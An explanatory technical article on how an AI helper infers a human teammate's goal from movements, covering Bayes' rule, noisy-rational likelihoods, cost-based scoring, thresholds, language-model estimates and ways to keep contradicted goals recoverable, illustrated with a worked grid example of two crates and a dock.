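# Goal recognition by an AI teammate from a human's movements: probability updates, thresholds and the risk of committing to a wrong goal

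## The task, the vocabulary and a worked case

Goal recognition is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from some of its actions. Much of the research treats the observer as a bystander, but here the observer is also a teammate. This teammate, the *helper*, is an AI agent or robot that watches a person move about a shared space and tries to shorten the person's job without being told what the job is.

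In *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026) explain that a mobile robot cannot keep questioning a worker who is concentrating on a task, so it must rely on what it can see, such as whether the worker is walking towards the loading area. In their simulation, the helper sees the whole grid, including where the human stands and faces, what the human carries, where the keys lie and which doors are open. It does not know which of several cells the human wants to reach or how the human chooses moves. The helper must choose an action at every step. Its score is the number of steps it saves the human, compared with the human working alone.

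Their running example has a red goal behind a blue door and a green goal behind a red door. The human wants the red goal and would need 17 steps alone, including a detour to fetch the blue key. The helper starts with even odds between the two goals. The blue key is no use for reaching the green goal, so after the human takes a few steps towards it, the probability of the red goal rises to about 0.8. The helper then fetches the key and opens the door, and the human notices and takes the shorter route, finishing in 11 steps instead of 17.

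### Belief and Bayes' rule

The helper's *goal set* is the list of every goal it considers possible. The set might contain three places on a floor or, as in the cooking task in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), up to 30 meals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) states that the set must include the human's real goal, because the robot reasons only over the goals in it.

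The helper assigns a probability to each goal. These probabilities sum to one, and statisticians call the full set the helper's *belief*. The *prior* is the belief just before a given move. Ghose and colleagues give every goal the same prior probability at the start, when nothing favours one goal over another.

The *likelihood* of a move is the probability that the human would make it if they had a given goal. Newcomers easily confuse this with the probability of the goal given the move, partly because of the name, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* calls "unfortunate, but now unavoidable". Ghose and colleagues use muffins and pancakes as an example of recipes that overlap. Someone making muffins will almost certainly mix a batter, but pancakes need batter too, so a person seen mixing one may well be making pancakes. The likelihood of mixing is close to one under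 both recipes, so likelihoods, unlike beliefs, need not sum to one across the goal set.

Bayes' rule gets from likelihoods to a new belief. For each goal, multiply the prior by the likelihood of the move just seen. Then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results again add up to one:

new belief in goal g = (prior of g × likelihood of the move under g) ÷ (sum of the same product over every goal)

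The new belief then serves as the prior for the next move. Because every product has the same divisor, the relative probability of any two goals depends only on their priors and the ratio of their likelihoods. If a move is three times as probable under muffins as under pancakes, the odds of muffins against pancakes triple. The odds don't change if the move is equally probable under both, however often the human repeats it. This is why Ghose and colleagues consider passive watching unreliable when goals begin with the same actions. Assembling a chair, for example, looks much like assembling a stool for much of the job.

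The helper uses these pieces in a loop. It observes the human's latest move, updates its belief, chooses an action and acts, and then the human moves again. Standing still counts as an action. Once the likelihoods are set, updating the belief is a routine calculation, and designs differ more in how the helper chooses its action. A helper can wait until one goal reaches a set probability, the *threshold*, and then *commit* to it, which means acting as if that goal were certain. Or it can keep weighing each possible action by the probabilities of all the goals. Either way, the helper's actions affect what it sees next. If it opens a door, the human replans, and the helper has to interpret the next moves in light of the new layout.

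Shen et al. and Ghose et al. both assume that the human keeps one goal for the whole task. This simplifies the mathematics, but people sometimes change goals partway through.

### Planning in reverse

Much of the earlier software for this problem compared observed actions with a handwritten library of plans. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced this library with a planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions leading to a goal. For each possible goal, they used the planner to check whether any optimal plan contains the observed actions in the observed order. If none does, the goal is ruled out. In their illustration, a person who starts in room A may be heading for room C, I or K. The observed moves fit a shortest route to I and one to K, but none to C, so the method rules out C but does not rank I and K.

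Such a filter can reject a person's true goal when they take an indirect route. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner described a walker on an 11-by-11 grid who has six possible goals and reaches goal E by a roundabout path. The path fits no lowest-cost plan for any of the six, so their earlier test would have rejected them all, including E. The revised method starts from a prior, derives likelihoods from the extra cost of the observed path, and applies Bayes' rule to rank the goals as the walk goes on. Goals A, B and C lead until step 3, C and D lead after step 7, and only E leads after step 11.

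Cognitive scientists had developed much the same approach while studying how people interpret one another's actions. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) opens with a woman who is walking down a street and suddenly turns and runs the other way. Onlookers immediately think of explanations, such as that she has forgotten something or has seen someone she wants to avoid. The researchers called this kind of inference "inverse planning". Planning leads from a goal to actions, and the observer runs a model of planning backwards to infer the goal from the actions. Their model assumes that people are roughly rational, mostly acting efficiently but occasionally doing something unexpected.

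*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) and *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared models of this type with people's judgements about animated figures in simple mazes. The 2009 article also presents the approach as a precise version of older ideas, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains behaviour by treating an agent as acting sensibly on its beliefs and desires. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledged the parallel with their own work and described the two efforts as independent. The psychologists' model needs an unbroken record of actions from the beginning, while the planning method can work with gaps in the record.

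A helper must choose what to do as well as recognise the person's goal. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) examines this choice when the person's actions are visible but their goal is hidden. It proves that choosing the best action is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a certain outcome. No known method solves large cases exactly in reasonable time, so designers take shortcuts. For instance, the helper that Shen and colleagues built picks the action with the greatest immediate benefit instead of planning a series of actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) still defines the recognition problem by a planning domain, a starting state, a finite set of candidate goals and an ordered sequence of observed actions.

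### Two crates and a dock

The human starts at (0,0) on a grid with no walls and moves one cell at a time north, south, east or west. The first coordinate counts cells east and the second counts cells north. The goal set contains crate L at (−3,6), crate R at (3,6) and dock D at (0,−6), each with a prior of 1/3. The human moves north three times and then west twice.

| Move | Human's position | Steps left to L | Steps left to R | Steps left to D |
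|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,0) | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| North | (0,1) | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| North | (0,2) | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| North | (0,3) | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| West | (−1,3) | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| West | (−2,3) | 4 | 8 | 11 |

Correct help saves the human 6 steps, and wrong help adds 8 because the human has to undo it or work around it. Each step the helper waits before acting lowers its score by 1, and a helper that never acts scores zero. The savings cover the whole job, including any lifting and carrying after the walk, so they can exceed the distances in the table.

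A step north is evidence against the dock (D) because the dock lies due south. A human heading for D who steps north wastes that step and needs another to get back. People sometimes walk the wrong way briefly, so D is still possible after one step north, but three in a row are stronger evidence against it.

The same three steps do not distinguish L from R. The crates are mirror images across the line the human is walking along, so they are equally far from every cell on it. A step north is therefore as probable for a human who wants L as for one who wants R, provided the human has no habit of approaching the two crates differently. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the crates stay even after one step north or six. L's probability still rises over these moves, because D loses probability and the crates share it equally. A helper that tracked only L's probability could easily mistake the rise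 for evidence that the human prefers L to R.

Moving west breaks the symmetry between L and R because it takes the human closer to L and further from R. On an open floor, someone heading for R would gain nothing by it. It also leads away from D.

How strongly a move favours a goal also depends on what else the human could sensibly have done. Ramírez and Geffner show this with three goals above a walker whose first move is up: L to one side, R to the other and M directly overhead. That move starts a shortest path to each goal, but it favours M because a walker bound for L or R could just as well have started sideways, while one bound for M had no other efficient first move. If the worked case had another crate at (0,6), each of the three steps north would raise that crate's odds against both L and R.

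### Too early and too late

A helper that picks one of the three goals at random before the human has moved will be right about once in three tries. Over three jobs, it saves 6 steps with the correct guess and adds 16 with the two wrong ones. A helper that watches all five moves has good reason to favour L, but by then the delay has used up 5 of the 6 steps that correct help would have saved. A helper that stops watching after the third move has lost 3 steps to the delay, and the crates are still equally likely.

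*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors in a grid world where a human wants to bring two coloured blocks together and the helper has to infer which two. If the helper infers the goal late, little is left to help with, while a premature wrong guess can bring a large penalty once the helper has to turn back. Small models that the team trained for this kind of inference sped up the human's work by 23 to 24.5 per cent. The general-purpose models GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, which had to answer in real time without extended reasoning, produced no speedup. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept switching direction and failed to pick up a block before the task ended.

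The result does not hold in every setting. When 12 people did simulated household tasks, help guided by Gemini-3-Flash produced a speedup of 23.4 per cent, compared with 19.7 per cent for help guided by a small model trained with the *MindZero* method. A gap of that size could easily be chance.

An older experiment, reported in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), compared the errors. Eight students used their arm movements to steer a robot towards an object on a table, while the robot blended in motion towards the object it had predicted. In a timid mode the robot never took full control; in an aggressive mode it took over as soon as its confidence passed a minimum. When the prediction was right and the grasp was difficult, every participant was slower with the timid mode. When the experimenters made the prediction wrong, the aggressive mode was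 slower on both easy and difficult grasps, and aggressive help towards the wrong object did more harm than any other combination. Eight people are a small sample, and the study measured seconds at a table rather than steps on a grid. Neither unit captures the loss of trust that participants described. Once they had seen the robot go wrong, they no longer trusted the aggressive mode, and they could not tell from its motion whether it was right.

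## How an observed move changes the probability of each goal

Counting the steps left shows which goals a move favours, but not by how much. To turn those counts into likelihoods, designers often use the *noisy-rational model*, which assumes that people usually, but not always, pick moves that bring their goal closer. For someone walking on a grid, it takes this form:

P(move | goal) ∝ exp(−β × steps left after the move)

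The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The helper computes the right-hand side for each of the four moves the human could have made, then divides each result by the total so that the four probabilities sum to one. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how strongly the modelled human favours moves that bring the goal closer. If β is zero, every move has a probability of one quarter under every goal, so the helper learns nothing by watching. If β is very large, the modelled human almost never wastes a step, so a single step that would be wasted under a goal nearly rules that goal out.

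*Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy With Implicit Guidance Agent* uses the same exponential form but measures progress by the value of the state that an action leads to, instead of by negative distance. This version also suits tasks where taking the shortest route is not the main concern.

### One update in full

If β is ln 3 (about 1.10), each extra step remaining to the goal divides a move's weight by three. On the open grid, every move takes the person either one step closer to a given goal or one step further from it. These differ by two steps, so a move closer is 9 times as likely as a move away.

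A human at (0,0) who wants crate L has 8 steps left after moving north or west, and 10 after moving south or east. North and west each have a relative weight of 9, and south and east each have a weight of 1, so the likelihood of a step north is 9/20, or 0.45. It is the same for crate R, with east and west swapped. Only a step south brings the human closer to the dock, so south has a weight of 9, the other three moves each have a weight of 1, and the likelihood of a step north is 1/12, or 0.083.

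| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of north | Prior × likelihood | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.3333 | 0.4500 | 0.1500 | 0.1500 ÷ 0.3278 = 0.458 |
| R | 0.3333 | 0.4500 | 0.1500 | 0.1500 ÷ 0.3278 = 0.458 |
| D | 0.3333 | 0.0833 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 ÷ 0.3278 = 0.085 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.3278 | 1 (apart from rounding) |

Repeating the calculation for each of the five moves gives these results.

| Move | Likelihood under L, R, D | Belief in L, R, D afterwards |
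|---|---|---|
| North to (0,1) | 0.450, 0.450, 0.083 | 0.458, 0.458, 0.085 |
| North to (0,2) | 0.450, 0.450, 0.083 | 0.492, 0.492, 0.017 |
| North to (0,3) | 0.450, 0.450, 0.083 | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 |
| West to (−1,3) | 0.450, 0.050, 0.083 | 0.899, 0.100, 0.001 |
| West to (−2,3) | 0.450, 0.050, 0.050 | 0.988, 0.012, below 0.001 |

Each step north multiplies the odds of either crate against the dock by 0.45 ÷ 0.083, or 5.4, so three such steps turn even odds into about 157 to 1. The odds between the two crates stay the same until the human turns west, and one step west multiplies them by 9. If the goal is the dock, a step west is slightly less likely on the last move than it was from (0,3), because the human has left the dock's column and can now get closer to it by going east as well as south.

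If the helper doesn't divide by the total over the four moves, which is easy to forget, it measures which goal is nearest instead of which goal the move suits. After the first step north, the human is 7 steps from the dock and 8 from each crate, so the raw weights favour the dock three to one over either crate. The dock's probability comes out at 0.6, even though the human has just walked away from it.

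β is also not an error rate. With β at ln 3, a human who starts out for a crate wastes one step in ten, because two of the four moves are good ones. A human who starts out for the dock has only one good move and wastes one step in four. A designer who picks β by imagining how often people blunder will get different blunder rates in different parts of the same room.

### When the helper misjudges β

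The jump from 0.498 to 0.899 depends on the assumption that people going to L are 9 times as likely to step west as people going to R. Suppose that, of many people observed at (0,3), 30 per cent of those going to L and 20 per cent of those going to R step west. People may do this for reasons that the distance formula leaves out, such as keeping clear of a forklift. The step west is then only 1.5 times as likely under L, and the correct belief in L is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20), or 0.60 (the dock's share is too small to matter). A helper that reports 0.90 for L will be wrong about four in ten of the people who step west, instead of the one in ten that 0.90 implies.

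The noisy-rational formula gives these percentages when β is about 0.20. If the human were this erratic throughout the walk, the three steps north would also be weaker evidence, and the dock would still have a probability of 0.17 after them. L would reach 0.51 after the first step west and 0.61 after the second, compared with 0.90 and 0.99 for the helper that uses β = ln 3. A helper that makes the opposite mistake and assumes a β of 0.20 for a purposeful walker is too cautious, since it still gives L a probability of 0.61 when the evidence justifies 0.99.

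Repeated moves can make overconfidence worse. The update treats moves as independent given the goal, so the helper applies the factor of 9 again at the second step west. If both steps are part of one detour around the forklift, the second adds almost no new evidence. Changing β can't fully fix this, because the update would still count the same cause twice.

One remedy is to estimate β from data. Jain and Argall (2019) did this in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* for people steering a robotic arm towards objects, with joystick commands as the observed moves. They chose the β that gave the lowest *log-loss* on data from a pilot experiment. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the helper gave to the true goal, so a confident mistake raises it far more than a hesitant one. In the forklift example, a helper that reports 0.60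 for L after a step west averages a loss of 0.67. A helper that ignores the step and treats the crates as equally likely averages 0.69, which is still better than the 0.98 averaged by an overconfident helper that reports 0.90.

The fitted value of β was 0.045, much smaller than ln 3, but the two numbers are on different scales because β multiplies whatever measure of progress the designer has chosen. Jain and Argall measured the angle between the user's command and the command an automatic controller would give, rather than counting steps. A β value taken from one system can't be interpreted in another without knowing its units.

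Twelve novices tested the arm. One version of the inference used only the distance from the arm to each object, and another also used the noisy-rational model of the user's commands. People finished faster with either version than without help, and fastest with the version that used their commands. But the article describes the unassisted trials first, then the distance-only version and then the fuller one, so practice may account for part of the gain.

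The same 12 people also watched 30 recorded arm movements steered by a human expert and named the object they thought the arm was heading for. The fuller version was right more of the time than they were, partly because people often preferred to say they weren't sure. Jain and Argall regard that caution as useful in assistive work, where wrong help is usually worse than none.

All 12 shared one β. In his dissertation, *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (2019), Jain fitted a separate value to each of 30 people, six of whom had spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy. He fitted each β to data from a training task that the person did before the test tasks. Log-loss was significantly lower with a person's own β than with the values fitted to other people (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that using another person's β makes predictions worse.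 Because the comparison was with other individuals' values, it doesn't show how much a personal β improves on one sensible value for the whole group.

The fitted values of β were also higher for people using a joystick than for people using a sip-and-puff device, which the user controls by breath, one dimension at a time. A helper therefore can't treat β as a fixed trait of the person, because it also depends on the device and the task. However, for some of the users with impairments, Jain found goals harder to infer from the joystick, probably because limited hand movement or tremor added noise.

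### Scoring the whole path

The step-by-step formula needs the distance left after each possible move. That is easy to compute on an open floor but harder when the human must fetch keys, open doors and carry things. Ramírez and Geffner get their likelihood from a planner instead. For each goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The *cost difference* is how much more the plan that fits the observations costs than the plan that departs from them. The score for each goal is

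1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × cost difference))

and the helper multiplies it by the prior and normalises as before.

After three steps north and one west, a human going to L can still get there in 9 steps total, the same as on the best route that avoids the observed path. The difference is zero, so the score is 1/2. For R, the total is 11 steps with the observed path and 9 without it, so with β at ln 3 the score is 1/10. For the dock, the totals are 14 and 6, and the score is below 1/6,000. Normalising the scores gives L a probability of 0.83, a little lower than the 0.90 from the step-by-step formula.

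A cost difference can be negative. If the human's first move were south, the shortest plan for the dock would take 6 steps with that move and 8 without it. The difference of −2 gives the dock a score of 0.9. The method therefore favours a goal that would take longer to reach without the observed move.

For path planning, Masters and Sardiña (2018) showed in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain* that a simpler formula gives identical results in all but one set of conditions. They also showed that the helper can rank the goals from just the starting point and the present position. The steps already walked count equally against every goal, so only the change in each goal's distance affects the ranking. On the grid, after the five moves, L is 5 steps closer than at the start, R is 1 step closer and the dock is 5 steps further away.

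Ranking goals correctly is easier than giving them the right probabilities. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) studied agents that waste effort whichever goal they have. They proved that when wandering adds the same cost to every goal, the cost-difference rule raises the leading goal's probability, even though an observer should become less sure of the agent's goal.

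Suppose that, on the running grid, the human steps south and then back north after the first step west. This detour adds 2 to the cost difference for every goal. L's score falls from 1/2 to 1/10 and R's from 1/10 to 1/82. The ratio between them rises from 5 to 8.2, and L's probability rises from 0.83 to 0.89, although the detour gives no evidence about which crate the human wants. This happens because the "1 +" in the formula lowers the score of a goal with a low cost difference more than it lowers the others, and this effect shrinks as the cost differences grow.

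Masters and Sardina's examples show this effect. An agent walked efficiently towards one of three goals and then circled on the spot. With β at 0.1, the probability of that goal rose from 0.42 on arrival to 0.48 after several loops. When the agent zigzagged instead, with β at 1, the probability reached 0.98 for one goal and later 0.995 for another. A rival rule, from Vered and colleagues, divides the cost of the lowest-cost route to a goal by the cost of the lowest-cost route that fits the observations. It gave a probability of only 0.45 to the goal the agent was walking straight towards, and as the agent wandered, the probability rose for whichever goal had the highest cost to reach.

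Masters and Sardina proposed a rule that lowers β when behaviour looks wasteful. It calculates that same ratio for every goal and takes the highest as a measure of rationality. The measure is 1 if the agent is on a shortest route to at least one goal, and less if it has wasted effort for every goal. The rule raises this measure to a power, which sets how sharply confidence falls, and uses the result as β. It also drops the "1 +". In the running case, the measure after the detour is 9 ÷ 11, because even L now takes 11 steps instead of 9. Squaring it, as Masters and Sardina do in their examples, gives a β of 0.67.

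| Rule | Belief in L before the detour | Belief in L after the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational, step by step (β = ln 3) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cost difference (β = ln 3) | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Self-adjusting (β = 1, then 0.67) | 0.88 | 0.79 |

With the step-by-step rule, the probabilities return to their starting values because the step back cancels the step south for all three goals. Only the self-adjusting rule lowers confidence because of the detour. That seems right for someone who is lost or distracted, but two wasted steps may be weak evidence of how purposefully a person will walk afterwards.

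The adjustment doesn't solve the forklift problem. Three steps north and one west lie on a shortest route to L, so the measure of rationality is still 1 and the rule stays at full confidence. The adjustment can detect moves that are wasteful for every goal, but not that people going to R often make a move that happens to look efficient for L. Finding that out takes data about how people really walk there. The 2019 evidence consists of proofs and constructed paths rather than trials with people, so it establishes how the formulas behave but not how often people's movements trigger the fault.

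### People who plan as they go

People often take a poor route because they haven't thought far enough ahead. Both approaches so far compare a person with someone who knows the best route, and treat departures from it as noise. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead builds limited planning into the likelihood. In its model, a person searches for a plan until they reach a randomly chosen limit on effort, carries out the partial plan and then searches again. The search is also slightly random.

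The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When the person makes a new move, the observer extends any plan that has run out of steps, gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the move, and drops those that have become very unlikely. It can bring a dropped goal back if the evidence changes. It doesn't need to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance, which helps it keep up with a moving person.

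One of the tests was a maze with locked doors, keys and three coloured gems. In one run, the agent picked up a key and later turned back for another, which it needed for a second door on the way to the blue gem. Turning back is strong evidence for the blue gem, because the second key would be pointless otherwise. After the turn, the observer that modelled planning switched to blue, but a noisy-rational observer kept a high probability on the yellow gem, because under its model undoing earlier moves is just another random slip, and slips are fairly common.

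Eight people watched ten such runs and estimated the probability of each goal. Their average estimates correlated at 0.89 with the planning-based observer's and at 0.51 with the noisy-rational observer's. This was a small pilot, and an observer that agrees with people can still be wrong about the goal.

The accuracy results are more mixed. A quarter of the way through the runs in the gem maze, the planning-based observer ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of cases, against 44 per cent for a noisy-rational observer that had seen the test paths in advance. Three-quarters of the way through, the planning-based observer was still at 74 per cent, while the noisy-rational one had reached 80. The planning-based observer was therefore more accurate early on, when a helper has most to offer. The test also favoured it, because the inefficient runs came from the same planning model it used. With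 runs by five people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported 79 per cent accuracy in the maze and 73 per cent in a word-spelling task with blocks, both at the three-quarter point.

None of this would change much for the two crates and the dock, because on an open floor even a person who plans only one step ahead can see which way a crate lies. The planning model is worth the extra computation where a sensible person can easily go wrong, as in a building with locked doors.

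### What human observers notice

People use more than movement to guess someone's goal. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked places, to test three kinds of information: which way the player moves, how long the player thinks first, and whether each goal is achievable. They recruited 100 people and analysed the answers of 95. Participants attempted puzzles themselves, some of them impossible, and then judged which of two goals another player was pursuing.

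Before seeing any move, participants leaned towards achievable goals, choosing them 61 per cent of the time. Much of this seems to be a preference for easy goals. Participants' answers correlated at 0.91 with a simple prior that was based on the length of the shortest solution and counted impossible goals as very hard.

A single informative move outweighed that preference. In one set of puzzles, participants gave the achievable goal an average probability of 0.56 at the start. This rose to 0.81 when the player moved towards it and fell to 0.24 when the player moved towards the impossible goal. In the running case, a similar easiness prior would give the dock a starting probability of about 0.39 instead of 0.33, because it is 6 steps away rather than 9. Three steps north would still lower that probability to 0.004.

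Thinking time had a smaller effect. When one goal was easy and the other hard, participants raised their probability for the easy goal from 0.69 to 0.86 if the player moved quickly, but only to 0.75 if the player paused first. They were right to give the pause some weight, because participants solving these puzzles themselves had planned for an average of 2.8 seconds when the goal was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was hard. In another set of puzzles, where a pause could suggest that the player was choosing between two good routes to the same goal, it made almost no difference to the answers (0.58 without the pause and 0.56 with it). A pause at (0,3) would be just as unhelpful for telling L from R, because a human going to either crate has two equally good moves from there.

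Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky then compared how well different ways of calculating the likelihood predicted participants' judgements. A planner that looks ahead a limited distance and replans did much better than Ramírez and Geffner's cost difference. However, in two of the three sets of puzzles the experimenters had chosen moves that fitted both goals equally well, so the cost difference could not favour either goal. The best combination overall was the easiness prior and the replanning likelihood, without thinking time. Adding thinking time improved the predictions only for the puzzles with one easy and one hard goal.

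A helper should infer the goal mainly from the person's moves, and rely on the prior mainly before it has seen any. It may also be worth including pauses where goals differ greatly in difficulty, but the helper should learn what pauses indicate from how long people actually take, since observers' judgements can also be wrong.

### Likelihoods from a language model

Calculating any of these likelihoods requires a formal description of the task, such as a map or a list of actions and their effects. A kitchen or workshop may not have one. A language model can instead estimate how plausible an action is from a description of the scene in ordinary language.

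*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines such estimates with Bayes' rule. A language model proposes a few possible goals or beliefs for a person and estimates each separate probability, including how likely the observed action would be under each proposal. If the answer is still uncertain after this calculation, the system considers earlier moments or adds another mental factor, such as what the person believes about the scene.

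The system averaged 81 per cent across five sets of questions about people's mental states. GPT-4o, the model that supplied its estimates, averaged 63 per cent when it answered directly. The gap was widest on questions with very long descriptions, where the system scored 76 per cent and GPT-4o scored 44. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o, so the gap may be a different size with them. The questions also had fixed answers, so they did not test live help. The method needs several calls to the language model per question.

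*AutoToM* reports that the language model may estimate likelihoods inaccurately when several hypotheses are similar. This applies to crates L and R while the human walks north, because those steps favour neither crate. If the model returned 0.50 for one crate and 0.40 for the other, the helper would treat the difference as real evidence and repeat the error at each step. Three such steps would turn even odds into nearly 2 to 1.

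*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method with a physical robot. A person and a robotic arm built a small structure together, each with a private picture of how it should look from their side. For each picture the person might have, a language model predicted the person's actions. It then compared those predictions with what the person had done, and a score for the match replaced the likelihood.

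Five graduate students needed an average of 5.2 steps with this inference and 6.4 when the robot used the same planner without it. The difference is in the expected direction, but with five people it could be chance. A robot trained by reinforcement learning averaged 10.2 steps, but four of the five participants gave up on it in frustration, so that figure mostly measures how long they kept trying.

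The probability of the correct picture started at 0.25 and rose, on average, after each update. But there were only two updates per task, and participants could also talk to the robot, so their moves may not account for the whole rise. Mangalindan and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty estimates as future work. A match score can rise for the right goal and still be far off as a probability, just as 0.90 was for a step west that justified 0.60.

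## Why contradicted goals should keep some probability

After three steps north, the dock's probability in the running case is about 0.003. The helper should keep that probability above zero because people take detours, make mistakes and change their minds. If the helper rounds it down to zero, later moves toward the dock can't raise it again. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 filter does something similar when it discards every goal that the observed moves don't fit.

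### Why a zero never recovers

If the dock's prior is zero, multiplying it by any likelihood gives zero. Bayes' rule then keeps the dock at zero after every move, as long as at least one other goal has a positive product of prior and likelihood. The human could walk to the dock and start work there without raising its probability.

The calculation breaks down when the moves contradict every remaining goal. Suppose the helper assumes that people never waste a step. The first step north then sets the dock's probability to 0 and leaves L and R at 0.5 each. When the human turns south at (0,3), that move has a likelihood of zero under both crates, and the dock already has a prior of zero. The product of prior and likelihood is therefore zero for all three goals, and the helper has to divide zero by zero. Many programs then return a "not a number" value, which spreads through every later update.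 Resetting each goal to 1/3 lets the updates continue. But if the helper then applies the step south, the dock goes to 1 and both crates go to 0, so the next step north causes the same breakdown.

In statistics, Cromwell's rule is the advice to avoid assigning probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken.

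Rounding can produce zero probabilities even when the model assigns none. Ordinary double-precision numbers can't hold a positive value below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. If a goal's odds fall by a factor of 5.4 with each observation, as the dock's do, they reach that limit after about 440 observations. A nine-step walk to a crate yields far fewer observations than that, but a joystick read 50 times a second supplies that many in about nine seconds. Storing the logarithms of the probabilities avoids the problem.

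### Noise, minimums and caps

With a finite β, the noisy-rational model gives every move some probability under every goal, so no single move can rule a goal out. A designer with a stricter planner can get the same protection by assuming that the human moves at random one time in ten. On a grid with four moves, the probability of any move under any goal then lies between 0.025 and 0.925, so a single move can change the odds between two goals by at most a factor of 37.

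Noise makes recovery possible but not quick. Each crate starts out 157 times as probable as the dock. At (0,3), a step south has a likelihood of 0.75 if the goal is the dock and 0.05 if it is either crate, so it multiplies the dock's odds against each crate by 15. The dock's probability rises to 0.05 after one step south, 0.42 after two and 0.91 after three.

The dock's probability recovers more slowly after a longer walk north. If the human takes five steps north before turning round, two steps south raise the dock's probability only to 0.02, and it takes four for the dock to become the most probable goal. The recovery is slow because the model assumes the human has one goal for the whole walk. If that goal is the dock, all five steps north were mistakes, and the helper needs a lot of evidence before that becomes the best explanation.

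A minimum probability shortens the wait. After each update, the helper raises any goal below the minimum to that value and scales the others down. With a minimum of 0.01, the dock reaches 0.69 after two steps south. The dock never falls below the minimum, however far north the human has walked, and the minimum changes nothing while every goal is above it. But if each of n goals keeps at least f, no goal can exceed 1 − (n − 1)f. For f = 0.01, that limit is 0.98 with three goals but only 0.71 with 30 recipes, so a helper with many possible goals needs a much smaller minimum.

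A cap instead limits the probability of the leading goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* uses a cap of 0.95, which still allows its robot to help because it starts helping above 0.8. A helper with the same cap and a threshold of 0.97 would never commit to a goal.

A cap of 0.95 on any one goal's probability leaves at least 0.05 for the other goals to share, but one of them can still shrink to almost nothing. While the human walks north, neither crate passes 0.5, so the cap never takes effect and doesn't protect the dock's probability. Even when a goal does exceed the cap, a goal at zero gets none of the excess if the helper divides it in proportion to the other goals' current probabilities.

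### Giving some evidence less weight

In the board game Gnomes at Night, two players move one token through a maze, but each player sees a different set of walls. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, built an agent called IntentMCTS that uses its partner's moves to infer which walls the partner sees. It infers walls rather than goals, but it could also rule out a possibility on weak evidence.

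For each direction out of each cell, the agent keeps an "open" count and a "blocked" count. Both start at 1, and the probability that the way is open is the "open" count divided by the sum of the two. When the partner moves east, the agent adds an amount c⁺ to the "open" count for east and a smaller amount c⁻ to the "blocked" count for every other direction. c⁻ is smaller because moving east shows that the way east is open, but the partner may have had no reason to try the other directions.

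Chen and colleagues link the two amounts, c⁺ and c⁻, by the condition p^c⁺ + (1 − p)^c⁻ = 1, where p is the current probability that the way is open. If p and c⁻ are both 0.5, c⁺ is about 1.77. One move east from an unexplored cell then raises the probability of an opening to the east from 0.5 to 0.73 and lowers the probability of an opening to the north from 0.5 to 0.40. No probability can reach 0 or 1, because both counts start above zero. But 0.73 seems too low, since the maze doesn't change and a partner who has just gone east has proved that the way is open.

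Eighteen students played with three versions of the agent. They reached the goal in 57 per cent of games with the full system and in 39 per cent with the simplest planner. All three versions used the same belief update, so the trial tested only the planning.

The method doesn't transfer neatly to goals because the goals' probabilities must sum to one, whereas each wall has its own probability. Evidence against the dock is therefore also evidence for the crates, and the helper can't discount one without discounting the other. It can discount whole moves, for instance by taking the square root of every likelihood. The dock then still has a probability of 0.04 after three steps north, but the steps south also count for less, so the dock reaches only 0.37 after two of them and 0.70 after three, which is slower than with noise alone. Discounting makes sense when one kind of evidence is less reliable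 than another, as a glance may be compared with a step. It doesn't help with a reversal in which the old and new evidence are of the same kind.

In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) make each new belief one-fifth old belief and four-fifths Bayesian update, so a goal keeps at least a fifth of its probability at each update, however badly the latest evidence fits it. People in their experiment steered a robot arm towards one of six objects with a game controller while an eye tracker followed their gaze. On the grid, the same blend would bring the dock to 0.64 after two steps south. It can't raise a goal's probability from zero, because a fifth of zero is zero.

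Twenty people retrieved objects much faster with this system than with two other controllers. Those controllers differed from it in many other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show whether the blending caused the speedup.

### Allowing for a change of goal

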